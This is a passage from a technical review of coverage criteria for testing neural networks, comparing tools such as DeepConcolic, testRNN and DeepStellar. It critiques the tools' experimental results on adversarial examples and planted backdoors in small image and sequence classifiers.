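DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a limit of 12 hours. In a few more minutes, DeepXplore could have worked through many other starting images. The comparison shows that DeepConcolic can reach higher coverage from a single starting image, but it doesn't show that DeepConcolic is the better way to reach a given level of coverage.

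A later comparison that gave DeepXplore more images had different results. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) ran DeepXplore from 500 images and DeepConcolic from one, with an activation threshold of 0.25. On the MNIST architecture from the DeepConcolic paper, DeepXplore covered 73.3% of the neurons and DeepConcolic 63.1%. On four classifiers of house numbers, the two tools' coverage differed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

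Dola and colleagues also checked whether the generated images resembled the training data. They trained two kinds of generative model to estimate how likely an image is under the training distribution, and both classified every DeepConcolic test as an outlier.

The rejected images may still have been readable. For MNIST, Dola and colleagues set the cut-off by separating digits from pictures of clothing, and a readable digit with a few odd pixels might fall on the wrong side. Also, on one network, one of the two models rejected less than 1% of the tests from another tool, DLFuzz, while the other rejected all of them. Still, the models' agreement on DeepConcolic is a reason to doubt that its tests represent inputs the network would receive in use.

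### Adversarial shares by criterion

Sun and colleagues also ran DeepConcolic with three structural criteria. They counted adversarial examples within an L∞ distance of 0.3 and, for every criterion except SS coverage, those within an L0 distance of 100 pixels.

| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
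| SS coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | – | – |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

No criterion was consistently the most productive. Under L∞, neuron coverage had by far the highest share on MNIST, but boundary coverage did on CIFAR-10. Switching from L∞ to L0 divided neuron coverage's share by 26 on MNIST but multiplied it by 7 on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues concluded that researchers should examine coverage criteria under several distances.

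Some of the adversarial examples were as close to the original as possible, with either only one pixel changed or no pixel changed by more than one brightness level out of 255. But the table is not a basis for ranking the criteria, because the runs had different starting points. Each neuron coverage run began with one image and derived every test from it, so an image that the network barely classified correctly could lead to many adversarial examples. The runs for SS and boundary coverage began with 1,000 images and targeted only a subset of the neurons. If the starting images count towards the total number of tests, they also lower the share of tests that are adversarial.

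The 0.02% for SS coverage on MNIST looks irreconcilable with the 5.8–18.9% from the ten small classifiers, which also used L∞. The two experiments measured different things:

| | Ten small classifiers | DeepConcolic on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| What the share counts | pairs of tests | single tests |
| Distance limit | no single limit | 0.3 |
| Neurons tested | all hidden and output neurons | a subset |
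| Starting images | drawn from a dataset | 1,000 sampled images |
| Type of network | fully connected | convolutional |

Counting pairs instead of single tests probably explains little of the gap. In the classifier with hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons, about 1,100 of the 13,235 test pairs (8.4%) were adversarial. If no two pairs shared an image, adversarial examples would make up 4.2% of single tests, still 210 times the DeepConcolic figure. The remaining differences must account for the rest, but the published results do not show how much each contributes.

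### The Lipschitz search

For Lipschitz coverage, Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with a baseline that does not use coverage. They took 50 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images and searched around each one for two inputs with a high ratio of output change to input change. The baseline drew up to a million random pairs from the same region.

For the first MNIST image, most of the random pairs had ratios below 2 and the highest was 3.23, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38. It also clearly outperformed random sampling on the other images.

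Random sampling is a weak baseline, however. Suppose an output adds up the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Raising every pixel by $d$ changes the output by $784d$, but moving each pixel up or down by $d$ at random typically changes it by only about $\sqrt{784}\,d = 28d$, because most of the changes cancel. Almost any directed search would beat random sampling here. A gradient search for the same ratio would have been a harder test.

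### The missing baseline

The experiments show that the generators can reach high coverage on small networks and that some of their tests are adversarial examples, but not that pursuing coverage led to those examples. The generators make small changes to images, and if a network has adversarial examples all around its training images, some of those changes will produce one by chance.

A fair test would compare the results with those of a plain attack given the same starting images, distance limit and computing time. Sun and colleagues did not run one for any of the structural criteria. This matters most for VGG16, where the gradient search itself started from an attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM).

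Results from Usman and colleagues suggest how strong such a baseline might be. When they applied FGSM to MNIST images, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, their classifier's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 28.4%. About 70% of the images thus became errors, with one gradient calculation each. DeepConcolic's highest share on MNIST under the same distance limit was 13.93%. The two figures do not measure the same ability, because the networks differ and DeepConcolic searches for small changes while FGSM makes the largest changes allowed. But adversarial examples within 0.3 are evidently so easy to find on MNIST that finding some is little evidence for a coverage criterion.

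A related early objection came from *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), which reports that, in a preliminary exploration, adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images were very sparse. If so, a generator would find adversarial examples in whichever part of that space it targeted. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) repeats the point and notes that researchers had demonstrated the criteria's efficacy through the adversarial examples found in testing. The criticism that coverage offers no advantage over methods such as FGSM was later familiar enough to appear in the literature review of *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022).

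Coverage could still be useful if it led to failures that a plain attack misses, but a count of adversarial examples would not show this. *RNN-Test* (2019), a study of recurrent networks, comes closer to testing it. The paper reports runs of several methods with attack objectives alone, coverage objectives alone, and both together. The resulting changes to the inputs showed no evident similarity, and adding a coverage objective made two existing methods more effective. However, that objective was a new criterion based on the states of recurrent networks, and it did better than neuron coverage. The result therefore supports coverage guidance in general more than the criteria in DeepConcolic.

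The baseline would not fix one limitation, because it would count the same type of failure. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) observes that most studies still judge coverage criteria by their response to adversarial examples, and argues that this can miss failures on ordinary or borderline inputs that no attack would generate.

### Later measurements

In the 2021 tutorial for DeepConcolic, several short runs on a classifier of clothing images produced few adversarial examples. In one run, Berthier and colleagues raised neuron coverage from 36.5% to 56.9% under the L0 norm with 92 new tests, four of which were adversarial. The linear programming and gradient runs for SS coverage found no adversarial examples. Of 1,768 inputs generated for an activity-recognition network, 54 (about 3%) were adversarial.

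Usman and colleagues measured how far ordinary test sets satisfy the MC/DC-style criteria. Their tool, DNNCov, calculates coverage under these criteria, along with neuron coverage and the DeepGauge measures. They applied it to the full test sets of five networks, using feature maps instead of single neurons for the convolutional layers.

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
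|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 5.8% | 44.2% | 10.6% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| SV | 63.5% | 35.7% | 8.4% | 51.6% | 28.7% |
| VS | 23.1% | 58.2% | 13.7% | 52.2% | 41.7% |
| VV | 100% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 99.6% | 46.9% |

VV coverage was the highest in every network, but the order of difficulty among the other criteria varied between networks. SS coverage was far below the 86.7–100% that Sun and colleagues achieved with tests made for the purpose. Such a gap would be expected, but the networks and features also differed.

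TinyTaxiNet, the runway network, is the closest of the five to a safety-critical application. Its four percentages are consistent with a total of 192 neuron pairs, in which case the 7,386 test images covered 53 pairs under SS and 90 under VV. Usman and colleagues interpret the low coverage as a sign of insufficient testing. However, a third of the neurons stayed inactive on every test image, and if no realistic image can activate them, some of the missing coverage may be impossible to achieve.

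Usman and colleagues also checked whether coverage rises when a test suite contains more failures. They replaced up to 10% of the images in 1,000-image MNIST suites with FGSM examples. SS, SV and VS coverage increased, while VV coverage was already at 100% and could not rise. In contrast, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* found a negative correlation for SS coverage, using a different network and attack. Usman and colleagues did not include a control suite with equally large random changes, so the increases they found may reflect unusual pixel patterns rather than the errors themselves.

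They then repeated the experiment with a backdoor. They added a small white square to 600 of the 60,000 training images, which taught the network to label any image with the square as a 7. Replacing up to 10% of a test suite with such images sharply increased the number of errors, but SS coverage stayed at 0% and VV coverage at 100%. SV and VS coverage fell slightly.

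## Coverage for recurrent networks: testRNN

A recurrent network reads its input in steps, for example one word at a time, and carries a memory from each step to the next. testRNN, the tool by Huang and colleagues, measures coverage of that memory. The MC/DC-style criteria do not describe how the memory changes over the steps.

### The LSTM cell

testRNN works on long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a widely used type of recurrent network. At step $t$, an LSTM layer receives the current input $x_t$, its own previous output $h_{t-1}$ (the hidden state) and its previous memory $c_{t-1}$ (the cell state). Both states start as vectors of zeros. The layer then computes

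$$\begin{aligned} f_t &= \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t + b_f) \\ i_t &= \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t + b_i) \\ o_t &= \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t + b_o) \\ g_t &= \tanh(U_g h_{t-1} + V_g x_t + b_g) \\ c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \\ h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The weights $U$ and $V$ and the biases $b$ are the same at every step. The vector $g_t$ holds the new information from the current step.

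The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates. The forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the old memory, so an entry near 1 keeps it and an entry near 0 erases it. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new information enters the memory, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory appears in the hidden state.

For example, a layer with a single unit might have an old memory of 0.8 and new information of −0.4. With gate values $f = 0.9$, $i = 0.5$ and $o = 0.6$, the new memory is 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52 and the hidden state is about 0.29. If only the forget gate $f$ changed, to 0.1, the memory would be −0.12 and the hidden state about −0.07, so a change in one gate can reverse the sign of what the layer passes on.

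### What feedforward criteria miss

A tester could "unroll" a recurrent network by writing out one copy of the layer for each step, and then apply the feedforward criteria. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) objected that the number of layers then varies with input length, which makes coverage hard to calculate. The follow-up, *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019), added that an unrolled layer has no fixed role, since the fifth copy might process a verb in one sentence and a noun in another.

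It is also unclear what counts as a neuron. *RNN-Test* treats the whole hidden state of a layer at one step as a single neuron, so a language model with two layers and ten steps has only 20 neurons. At most four inputs covered them all, even at a threshold of 0.5. Huang and colleagues count each entry of the hidden state as a neuron. If a tester ignores the step at which an entry becomes active, a sentence that activates it early meets the same requirement as one that activates it late.

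The DeepGauge criteria, which compare each neuron's output with its range in training, have the opposite problem on some networks. On a classifier of film reviews, 5,000 tests covering both possible labels reached only 37% k-multisection coverage and 1% boundary coverage. Huang and colleagues attribute the low coverage to activations that stay within a small interval.

### The quantities testRNN measures

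A hidden state may have a hundred or more entries, so testRNN summarises it with two sums, one over its positive entries and one over its negative entries:

$$\xi_t^+ = \sum_{i:\, h_t(i) > 0} h_t(i), \qquad \xi_t^- = \sum_{i:\, h_t(i) < 0} h_t(i)$$

The change from one step to the next is

$$\Delta\xi_t = |\xi_t^+ - \xi_{t-1}^+| + |\xi_t^- - \xi_{t-1}^-|$$

For example, if the hidden state goes from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, −0.6, −0.3), the positive sum rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the negative sum falls from −0.2 to −0.9, so $\Delta\xi_t = 0.8$.

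The sums can hide large changes. If the state goes from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.5), both entries change by 0.4, but $\Delta\xi_t$ is zero. A later layer that reads the two entries separately might still give a very different output.

The third quantity is the mean value of the forget gate:

$$R_t(f,x) = \frac{1}{|f_{x,t}|} \sum_{i} f_{x,t}(i)$$

Huang and colleagues call it the forget rate, which is a confusing name because a high value means that the layer remembers more.

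### Cell, gate and sequence coverage

Cell coverage and gate coverage each have one requirement per time step. For sequences of length $n$ and thresholds $\alpha_h$ and $\alpha_f$ chosen by the user,

$$CC(T) = \frac{|\{t : \exists x \in T,\ \Delta\xi_t(x) > \alpha_h\}|}{n}, \qquad GC(T) = \frac{|\{t : \exists x \in T,\ R_t(f,x) > \alpha_f\}|}{n}$$

Cell coverage thus requires a large change in the hidden state at every step, and gate coverage requires a step at which the layer keeps most of its memory. Huang and colleagues wanted gate coverage to check whether a cell discards a suitable amount of information. But it does not require a low gate value, so a suite can reach 100% coverage without making the network discard most of its memory at any step.

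Sequence coverage is the only one of the three criteria that concerns the order of values. It divides the range of $\xi_t^+$ or $\xi_t^-$ into a few intervals, assigns each interval a letter, and writes the values over successive steps as a word. With "a" for low and "b" for high, a sum that starts low, rises and falls again might give "aabbba". Coverage is the share of possible words that the tests produce.

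The number of possible words grows exponentially with the number of steps. Six steps give 2⁶ = 64 words with two letters and 3⁶ = 729 with three. A network that reads a 28-row image row by row takes 28 steps, which gives 2²⁸ (about 268 million) words even with two letters. Each test produces one word for each of the two sums, so 2,000 tests could cover at most 0.0007% of the words for either sum. The user therefore picks a short range of steps. Some words may also be impossible for the network to produce.

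Huang, Sun and colleagues generalised and renamed the criteria while revising their longer study, *Test Metrics for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), up to 2021.

| Name in the tool | Later name | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gate coverage | Boundary coverage | mean forget-gate value at each step |
| Cell coverage | Stepwise coverage | change in the hidden state at each step |
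| Sequence coverage | Temporal coverage | pattern of the hidden state over many steps |

Temporal coverage also shortens the sequence before assigning letters, using a standard method for time series called SAX. In the experiments, it reduced each curve to five values and used three letters, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns regardless of input length. This makes the criterion practical but loses detail. For the film reviews, the five values summarise 101 word positions, about 20 words each, so a change of order within a group may not change the pattern.

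### Generating tests without aiming at the criteria

The original tool mutates inputs from the training set. For images, it follows the network's gradient, with a random step size and number of steps. For text, it replaces words with synonyms, or randomly inserts, swaps or deletes words. A misclassified mutant counts as a fault only if it lies inside one of the oracle's L2 balls.

In the tool paper, Huang and colleagues avoided using the metrics as targets to prevent "gaming against criteria", following advice from Chilenski and Miller's 1994 work on MC/DC. If a generator builds a test for each requirement, high coverage follows from the method and is little evidence that the tests are thorough in other ways. Engineers of aircraft software likewise write their tests first and measure coverage afterwards. DeepConcolic, by contrast, builds each test to meet a particular requirement.

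The later study reversed this decision. Huang and colleagues added a genetic algorithm that aims at unmet requirements, because random mutation left many of them uncovered. It works as follows:

1. Start with an existing test that is close to meeting the requirement.
2. Rank the current candidates by their distance from the requirement, and keep the best few.
3. Mutate each of these at random several times, and add the results to the candidates.
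4. Repeat until a candidate meets the requirement or the algorithm reaches its limit.

For boundary and stepwise coverage, the distance is the threshold minus the current value. For temporal coverage, it is the sum of the five values' distances from their target intervals. Suppose the letters a, b and c stand for values below −0.43, between −0.43 and 0.43, and above 0.43. The curve (−1.0, 0.9, 0.1, −0.8, 0.2) is then encoded as "acbab". Its distance from the pattern "bbcca" is 0.57 + 0.47 + 0.33 + 1.23 + 0.63 = 3.23. The algorithm favours mutants that reduce this distance.

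Genetic algorithms usually also combine pairs of candidates, but Huang and colleagues left this step out because half of one review joined to half of another may make no sense. They describe the resulting algorithm as essentially a greedy search.

A failure is less trustworthy if the mutation may have changed the correct answer. Huang and colleagues state that all four text operations preserve meaning, but deleting a random word can turn "not good" into "good". Their method for molecules is much safer. One network predicts lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, from a string of characters describing the molecule. Several strings can describe the same molecule, so the tool reorders the atoms and writes a new string. The correct answer cannot change, so the oracle needs no distance limit. But the network predicts a number rather than a label, so the failure count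 depends on how large a difference counts as a failure.

### The handwritten-digit demonstration

The tool paper demonstrates testRNN on an LSTM that reads MNIST digits one row at a time. The network has two LSTM layers followed by two ordinary layers, and its test accuracy is 98.7%. Huang and colleagues generated 2,000 tests and measured coverage of the second LSTM layer, with thresholds of 6 for cell coverage and 0.85 for gate coverage. Each of these criteria had 28 requirements, one per row, so each row accounts for 3.6 percentage points of coverage. Sequence coverage used steps 19 to 24 and two letters.

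They also plotted the number of adversarial examples against the radius of the oracle's balls, and suggested comparing networks by the area under this curve. The comparison would then not depend on a single radius, though it would still depend on how the tool generates its tests.

Huang and colleagues also counted how often the tests met each requirement. The tests met the cell requirement more often at the fourth step than at most others, and Huang and colleagues suggest that such steps may contribute more to the classification. A simpler explanation is that the digits usually begin around the fourth row, after several blank ones, so the first ink causes a large change. In the later study, they similarly conclude from the smaller changes in the hidden state at the lower rows that the top half of an image is usually enough to classify it. Blanking out the bottom half and measuring the accuracy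 would test this directly.

### Results on four networks

The later study tested the digit network, the film-review classifier (86.2% accuracy), the lipophilicity network, and a video classifier that distinguishes 101 human activities (88.6% accuracy). For each network, Huang and colleagues started from 200 training inputs and compared random mutation with mutation guided by the genetic algorithm. Both methods produced 10,000 tests, or 2,000 for the lipophilicity network. The table gives averages over five runs, with random mutation first in each cell and guided mutation second.

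| Network | Adversarial examples | Seeds that led to one | Boundary coverage | Stepwise coverage | Temporal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 226 / 244 | 18 / 32 | 57% / 100% | 52% / 100% | 66% / 79% |
| Film reviews | 308 / 367 | 88 / 97 | 84% / 100% | 40% / 58% | 77% / 82% |
| Lipophilicity | 812 / 834 | 190 / 194 | 95% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 95% |
| Video | 3,613 / 4,201 | 112 / 156 | 82% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 31% / 66% |

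This experiment has a baseline without coverage guidance, unlike the DeepConcolic experiments. Guidance increased the number of adversarial examples on every network, but only by 3–19%. The number of seeds that led to at least one failure rose more on the digits (78%) and video (39%). This increase may matter more to a tester than finding many variants of the same failure.

On the digits, coverage rose much more than failures did, probably because boundary and stepwise coverage have few requirements. The 57% boundary coverage is consistent with covering 12 of the 21 rows that Huang and colleagues tested. A few tests aimed at the other nine rows could raise coverage to 100% and leave the rest of the suite almost unchanged. In a larger run of 100,000 tests on the digits, guidance raised the three coverage figures from 57–70% to 100% but increased the number of adversarial examples by only 3%,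 from 1,778 to 1,830.

Part of the gain may come from larger changes to the inputs. The adversarial examples from guided mutation were on average 27% further from their seeds on the digits and 21% further on the video frames, but they were closer on the film reviews. Distance therefore does not explain the gain on the reviews. The two methods had the same number of tests but probably not the same computing time, since the genetic algorithm may run the network on many candidates before it adds one test to the suite.

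Another problem is that the average distances reported between adversarial examples and their seeds exceed the oracle's radius. By definition, an adversarial example should lie within that radius. The radius is 0.01 for digits, 0.05 for reviews and 0.1 for video, but the average distances were at least 1.18 for digits, 0.10 for reviews and 1.03 for video. A separate comparison on the digits gives an average distance of 0.006, so the study may have used different units for the radii and the distances. If it did not, many of the counted failures lie outside the oracle's radius.

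### Do the criteria respond to meaningful differences?

Huang and colleagues also checked whether coverage increases with the variety of the tests. They generated 5,000 tests from 100 digit images, first using images of a single digit and then images of all ten. Neuron coverage was already 93% with one digit. With all ten, boundary coverage rose from 10% to 95%, stepwise coverage from 43% to 86% and temporal coverage from 38% to 79%. The new criteria therefore distinguish a narrow suite from a varied one much better than neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, which is a weak baseline.

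A second comparison is weaker. A minimal suite with 100% neuron coverage of the digit network had only 10% boundary coverage, 0% stepwise coverage and 10% temporal coverage. Huang and colleagues conclude that the new criteria capture behaviour the old ones miss. But a minimal suite is small by design, and each test can cover only one temporal pattern, so any suite of a few dozen tests would leave most of the 243 patterns uncovered. Random suites of the same size would have been a useful control.

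The backdoor experiment is better controlled. Huang and colleagues trained one normal digit network and another that gives a chosen label to any image with a small mark on it. They measured the coverage of the training images in three classes, then added either clean or marked test images. On the normal network, the marked images added no more coverage than the clean ones. On the attacked network, clean images added no coverage, but marked images raised stepwise coverage in all three classes, including from 18% to 25% in one class.

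So the same images produced new internal behaviour only in the network with the backdoor. But the effect was small, since 18% and 25% are only 5 and 7 of the 28 steps, and boundary coverage did not change. The test also required images with the mark, which a tester looking for an unknown backdoor would not have. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that accurate detection would need more refined metrics.

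The testRNN paper also compares the tool with a gradient attack on two digit images. It measures how widely the adversarial examples spread around the original image by averaging the cosine similarity between the directions of change and reversing the sign, so higher values mean more variety. testRNN scored about −0.28 and the attack about −0.58. But with 784 pixels, the random noise that testRNN adds to images points in almost unrelated directions, so it would score well without any coverage guidance. The comparison favours random mutation over gradients but doesn't show whether the coverage criteria contribute.

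### State-machine criteria: DeepCruiser and DeepStellar

Du and colleagues instead turned the network into a small state machine. They ran training inputs through it and recorded the state vector at every step. They then reduced the vectors to $k$ dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. Dividing each dimension into $m$ intervals gives $m^k$ boxes, and each box that a training input visits becomes one abstract state. A move from one box to another is a transition.

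DeepCruiser also records which inputs lead to which transitions, while DeepStellar records only how often each transition occurs. Both use basic state coverage, the share of the states visited in training that the tests also visit. With $\hat{S}_T$ for the states visited by the tests and $\hat{S}_M$ for those visited in training,

$$BSCov(T) = \frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M|}{|\hat{S}_M|}$$

Basic transition coverage is the same ratio for transitions. Other criteria give more weight to common states or transitions, or count new states just outside the region seen in training. Unlike testRNN, these criteria treat the hidden state as a position in space rather than a pair of sums, so they can separate two states whose sums match. But a transition spans only two steps, while testRNN's temporal coverage can describe a longer pattern.

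When DeepStellar failed to reach 100% coverage in their comparison, Huang and colleagues suggested that some of its requirements might be impossible to meet. But every requirement for basic state and transition coverage can be met, since at least one training input meets each one. The mutants of the experiment's 100 seeds may not have met them all.

The percentages depend heavily on the size of the boxes. On a speech recogniser, the same 100 recordings covered 67.9% of states with three dimensions and ten intervals, but only 1.7% with six dimensions and twenty intervals. In the DeepCruiser experiments, Du and colleagues mutated 100 recordings for 12 hours by changing properties such as volume, speed and background noise. State coverage rose from 26.1% to 43.2% with the largest boxes and from 5.5% to 28.4% with the smallest.

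DeepStellar also includes a control that many such studies lack. Du and colleagues added either 1,100 adversarial recordings or 1,100 mildly altered ones to the original 100. With large boxes, state coverage rose to about the same level in both cases (74.1% and 74.5%), but with small boxes it rose to 13.9% for the adversarial recordings and only 7.2% for the altered ones.

The main DeepStellar experiment compared several ways of generating tests for an LSTM digit classifier. Each method ran for six hours from 100 seeds. DeepTest, an earlier tool, used neuron coverage on the unrolled network.

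| Method | State coverage | Transition coverage | Unique adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| DeepTest | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |

Both guided methods found many more failures than random testing, which is evidence that coverage feedback can help a search. But final transition coverage did not predict the number of failures. The method with the second-lowest transition coverage found the most failures, more than twice as many as the method with the highest. The methods ranked in the same order on a second classifier, built from a simpler type of recurrent cell, where state guidance found 69,777 failures, transition guidance 35,228 and random testing 19,738. The random result of 2,219 on the LSTM may be a misprint, because it would mean state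 guidance found 39 times as many failures as random testing, while the paper's summary says only three times.

### RNN-Test and the value of a coverage figure

*RNN-Test*, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Huawei, uses coverage as one part of a gradient search. Its hidden state coverage counts an entry of the hidden state as covered when it is the largest in its vector, because the largest entry is likely to influence the prediction most. This is close to DeepGauge's top-k coverage with $k = 1$, applied at each time step. The published formula counts each input's entries separately. Each vector has one largest entry, so the formula would give every test suite the same value, one divided by the length of the vector. The measure makes sense only if it combines the tests and counts a position as covered if any test makes its entry the largest.

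Cell state coverage instead divides the range of the memory after $\tanh$ into five sections and counts how many entries fall into each. Neither criterion needs training data, unlike the thresholds in testRNN and the boxes in DeepStellar.

When used as the only search objective, these criteria were more effective than neuron coverage. On a speech recogniser, searches guided by cell state coverage made the transcription worse in 55% of cases, compared with 40% for hidden state coverage and 10% for neuron coverage. But a gradient attack with no coverage objective succeeded in 90% of cases, and adding any of the three criteria did not change that rate. On a spelling corrector, adding cell state coverage to the attack lowered its success rate from 73.6% to 70.8%. The benefit of adding a coverage objective to a gradient attack therefore depends on the network.

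Guo, Zhao and their co-authors also compared coverage with how much each method reduced a network's performance. The correlations were weakly positive or even negative, though they did not publish the figures. For the same number of inputs, different methods mostly reached coverage within about 5% of one another, despite large differences in effectiveness. They concluded that coverage depends strongly on the number of tests and may not indicate how well a method works, but can still help guide a search.

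Their comparison with testRNN on handwritten digits also needs care. Of the 500 tests RNN-Test generated, 56–70% were adversarial examples, compared with 1.3% of 2,000 for an earlier version of testRNN using random mutation and 3.2% using targeted mutation. RNN-Test uses gradients and stops working on an image once it finds a failure, whereas testRNN keeps adding mutants whether or not they fail. The targeted mutants were also almost four times as far from the originals as the random ones, so the increase from 1.3% to 3.2% may be due more to distance than to coverage.

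## Does higher neuron coverage find more defects?

Between 2019 and 2025, several research groups tested whether test suites with higher coverage expose more defects. Most found little or no relation, although results varied widely between networks. The groups also differed in what they counted as a defect and how they used coverage, so their results are hard to combine.

### Kinds of defect

Most of the studies count adversarial examples as defects. An attack can produce thousands of these automatically, but they only show that a network is not robust to small, contrived changes. Other studies count ordinary inputs that the network misclassifies, such as a badly written 4 that it classifies as a 9. These are closer to the mistakes a user would encounter, but they are harder to collect because somebody has to label the inputs and an accurate network misclassifies few of them.

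A researcher can also plant a fault, for example by training a network with a backdoor, and then check whether the tests respond to it. In the backdoor experiments described earlier, SS coverage did not respond and testRNN's stepwise coverage rose a little. Planting a fault ensures that its cause is known, but the fault may not resemble those that arise in normal training.

Some attacks do not fool the network, so Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, distinguish adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network, from error-revealing inputs, which the network gets wrong. Error-revealing inputs include some natural images.

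The number of failures can also be much larger than the number of faults. If a network misclassifies every 7 that has a bar through it, 50 such images produce 50 failures, probably with a single cause. In ordinary software, a programmer could trace 50 crashes to one line of code, but a network has no such line, and most studies count the failures.

### Coverage as a measure and as a target

A tester can measure the neuron coverage of an existing test suite or use coverage as a target when generating a new one. If coverage is a good measure, then of two equally large suites, the one with higher coverage should usually expose more defects. If it is a good target, the same generator should find more defects with that target than without it.

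Coverage could be useful for guiding a search or for ranking finished test suites without being useful for both. In the DeepStellar experiments, for example, coverage guidance helped the search find failures, but a tester who ranked the finished suites by transition coverage would have picked the wrong one.

### Adding a coverage term to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage mainly as a target. They took two standard attacks, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD), which both follow the network's gradient to find a small change that causes an error. To each attack they added a term that rewards even activity within a layer. The extended CW attack looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that minimises

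$$a \cdot L(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda \sum_{l} D\big(out_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

The first part is small when the network misclassifies the new image, and the second is small when the change is slight. In the third part, $D$ measures how far the activity of layer $l$ is from a uniform distribution $U$. The weight $\lambda$ ranged from 0 to 100,000.

The attacks reward evenly spread activity in order to switch on inactive neurons, and this usually worked. At an activation threshold of 0.2, the original images covered about 23% of the neurons on average, and the attacks raised this by a relative 17%. At a threshold of zero, coverage was already 86% and rose by less than 5%. But on one of the driving networks, average coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by 16%, so rewarding evenly spread activity is not quite the same as rewarding coverage.

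Harel-Canada and colleagues used eight networks: four digit classifiers, two classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs and two networks that predict a steering angle. For each suite, they took 100 images, with the classes equally represented, and altered them with the attack. They produced 2,095 suites by using different settings. They measured defect detection as the share of altered images that the network got wrong. For steering, they divided the angles into 25 intervals of two degrees so they could treat the prediction like a label.

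Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds give 64 possible correlations between coverage and attack success. Only two were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. The correlations at a threshold of 0.2 illustrate the inconsistency.

| Network | Task | CW | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | digits | −0.23 | −0.52 |
| FCNet10 | digits | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Conv1DNet | digits | – | −0.37 |
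| Conv2DNet | digits | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| ResNet56 | photographs | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet121 | photographs | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| DAVE2 | steering | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| DAVE2-N | steering | – | −0.10 |

Both strong positive correlations come from FCNet10 under CW, and the corresponding values under PGD are slightly negative. Two networks have no CW values at any threshold, possibly because the attack succeeded equally often in every suite, so 56 correlations remain.

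Most of the 33 negative correlations are weak, so their count overstates how one-sided the finding is. Only 19 of all the correlations are at least moderate by the study's own scale (0.3 or more in absolute value), and of these ten are negative and nine positive. The data are good evidence that coverage does not reliably predict attack success, but much weaker evidence that raising coverage generally makes a test suite worse.

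### Naturalness and balance

Harel-Canada and colleagues also asked whether the images still looked realistic. They used two standard scores that rely on a network trained on ordinary photographs. The Inception Score is higher when the images are easy to recognise and varied, and the Fréchet Inception Distance compares the generated images with the originals. They left out the digit classifiers because the scores are not meant for handwriting. Only one of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness was strong and positive, and 44 were negative.

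This result is less surprising than the one on defects, because the coverage term rewards additional changes to the image, and a score that compares the image with its original tends to get worse as the changes grow. DeepXplore's coverage objective had a similar effect.

The third property was the balance of the network's predictions. A suite that drives nearly every image towards the same wrong label exercises only a small part of the network's possible behaviour. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured balance with Pielou's evenness, a formula from ecology:

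$$J = -\frac{1}{\ln C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $p_i$ is the share of predictions that fall in class $i$. If the predictions spread evenly over ten classes, $J$ is 1. If half of them fall in one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, $J$ is about 0.78.

Three of the 64 correlations with balance were strong and positive, and 21 were negative. Harel-Canada and colleagues explain the negative correlations by suggesting that some classes activate more neurons than others, so the attack raises coverage by pushing images towards those classes. That seems plausible, but only a third of the correlations were negative, so the abstract's statement that higher coverage leads to "more biased prediction preferences" is too general.

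### Competing objectives

The added term also weakened the attacks directly.

| Weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

An attack that must satisfy an extra objective has less freedom to cause an error, which alone can produce a negative correlation between coverage and attack success. Suppose that suites made without the extra objective have about 22% coverage and 65% attack success, and suites made with its heaviest weight have about 30% coverage and 35% success. Pooling the two groups would link higher coverage to lower attack success, even if coverage made no difference among suites with the same weight.

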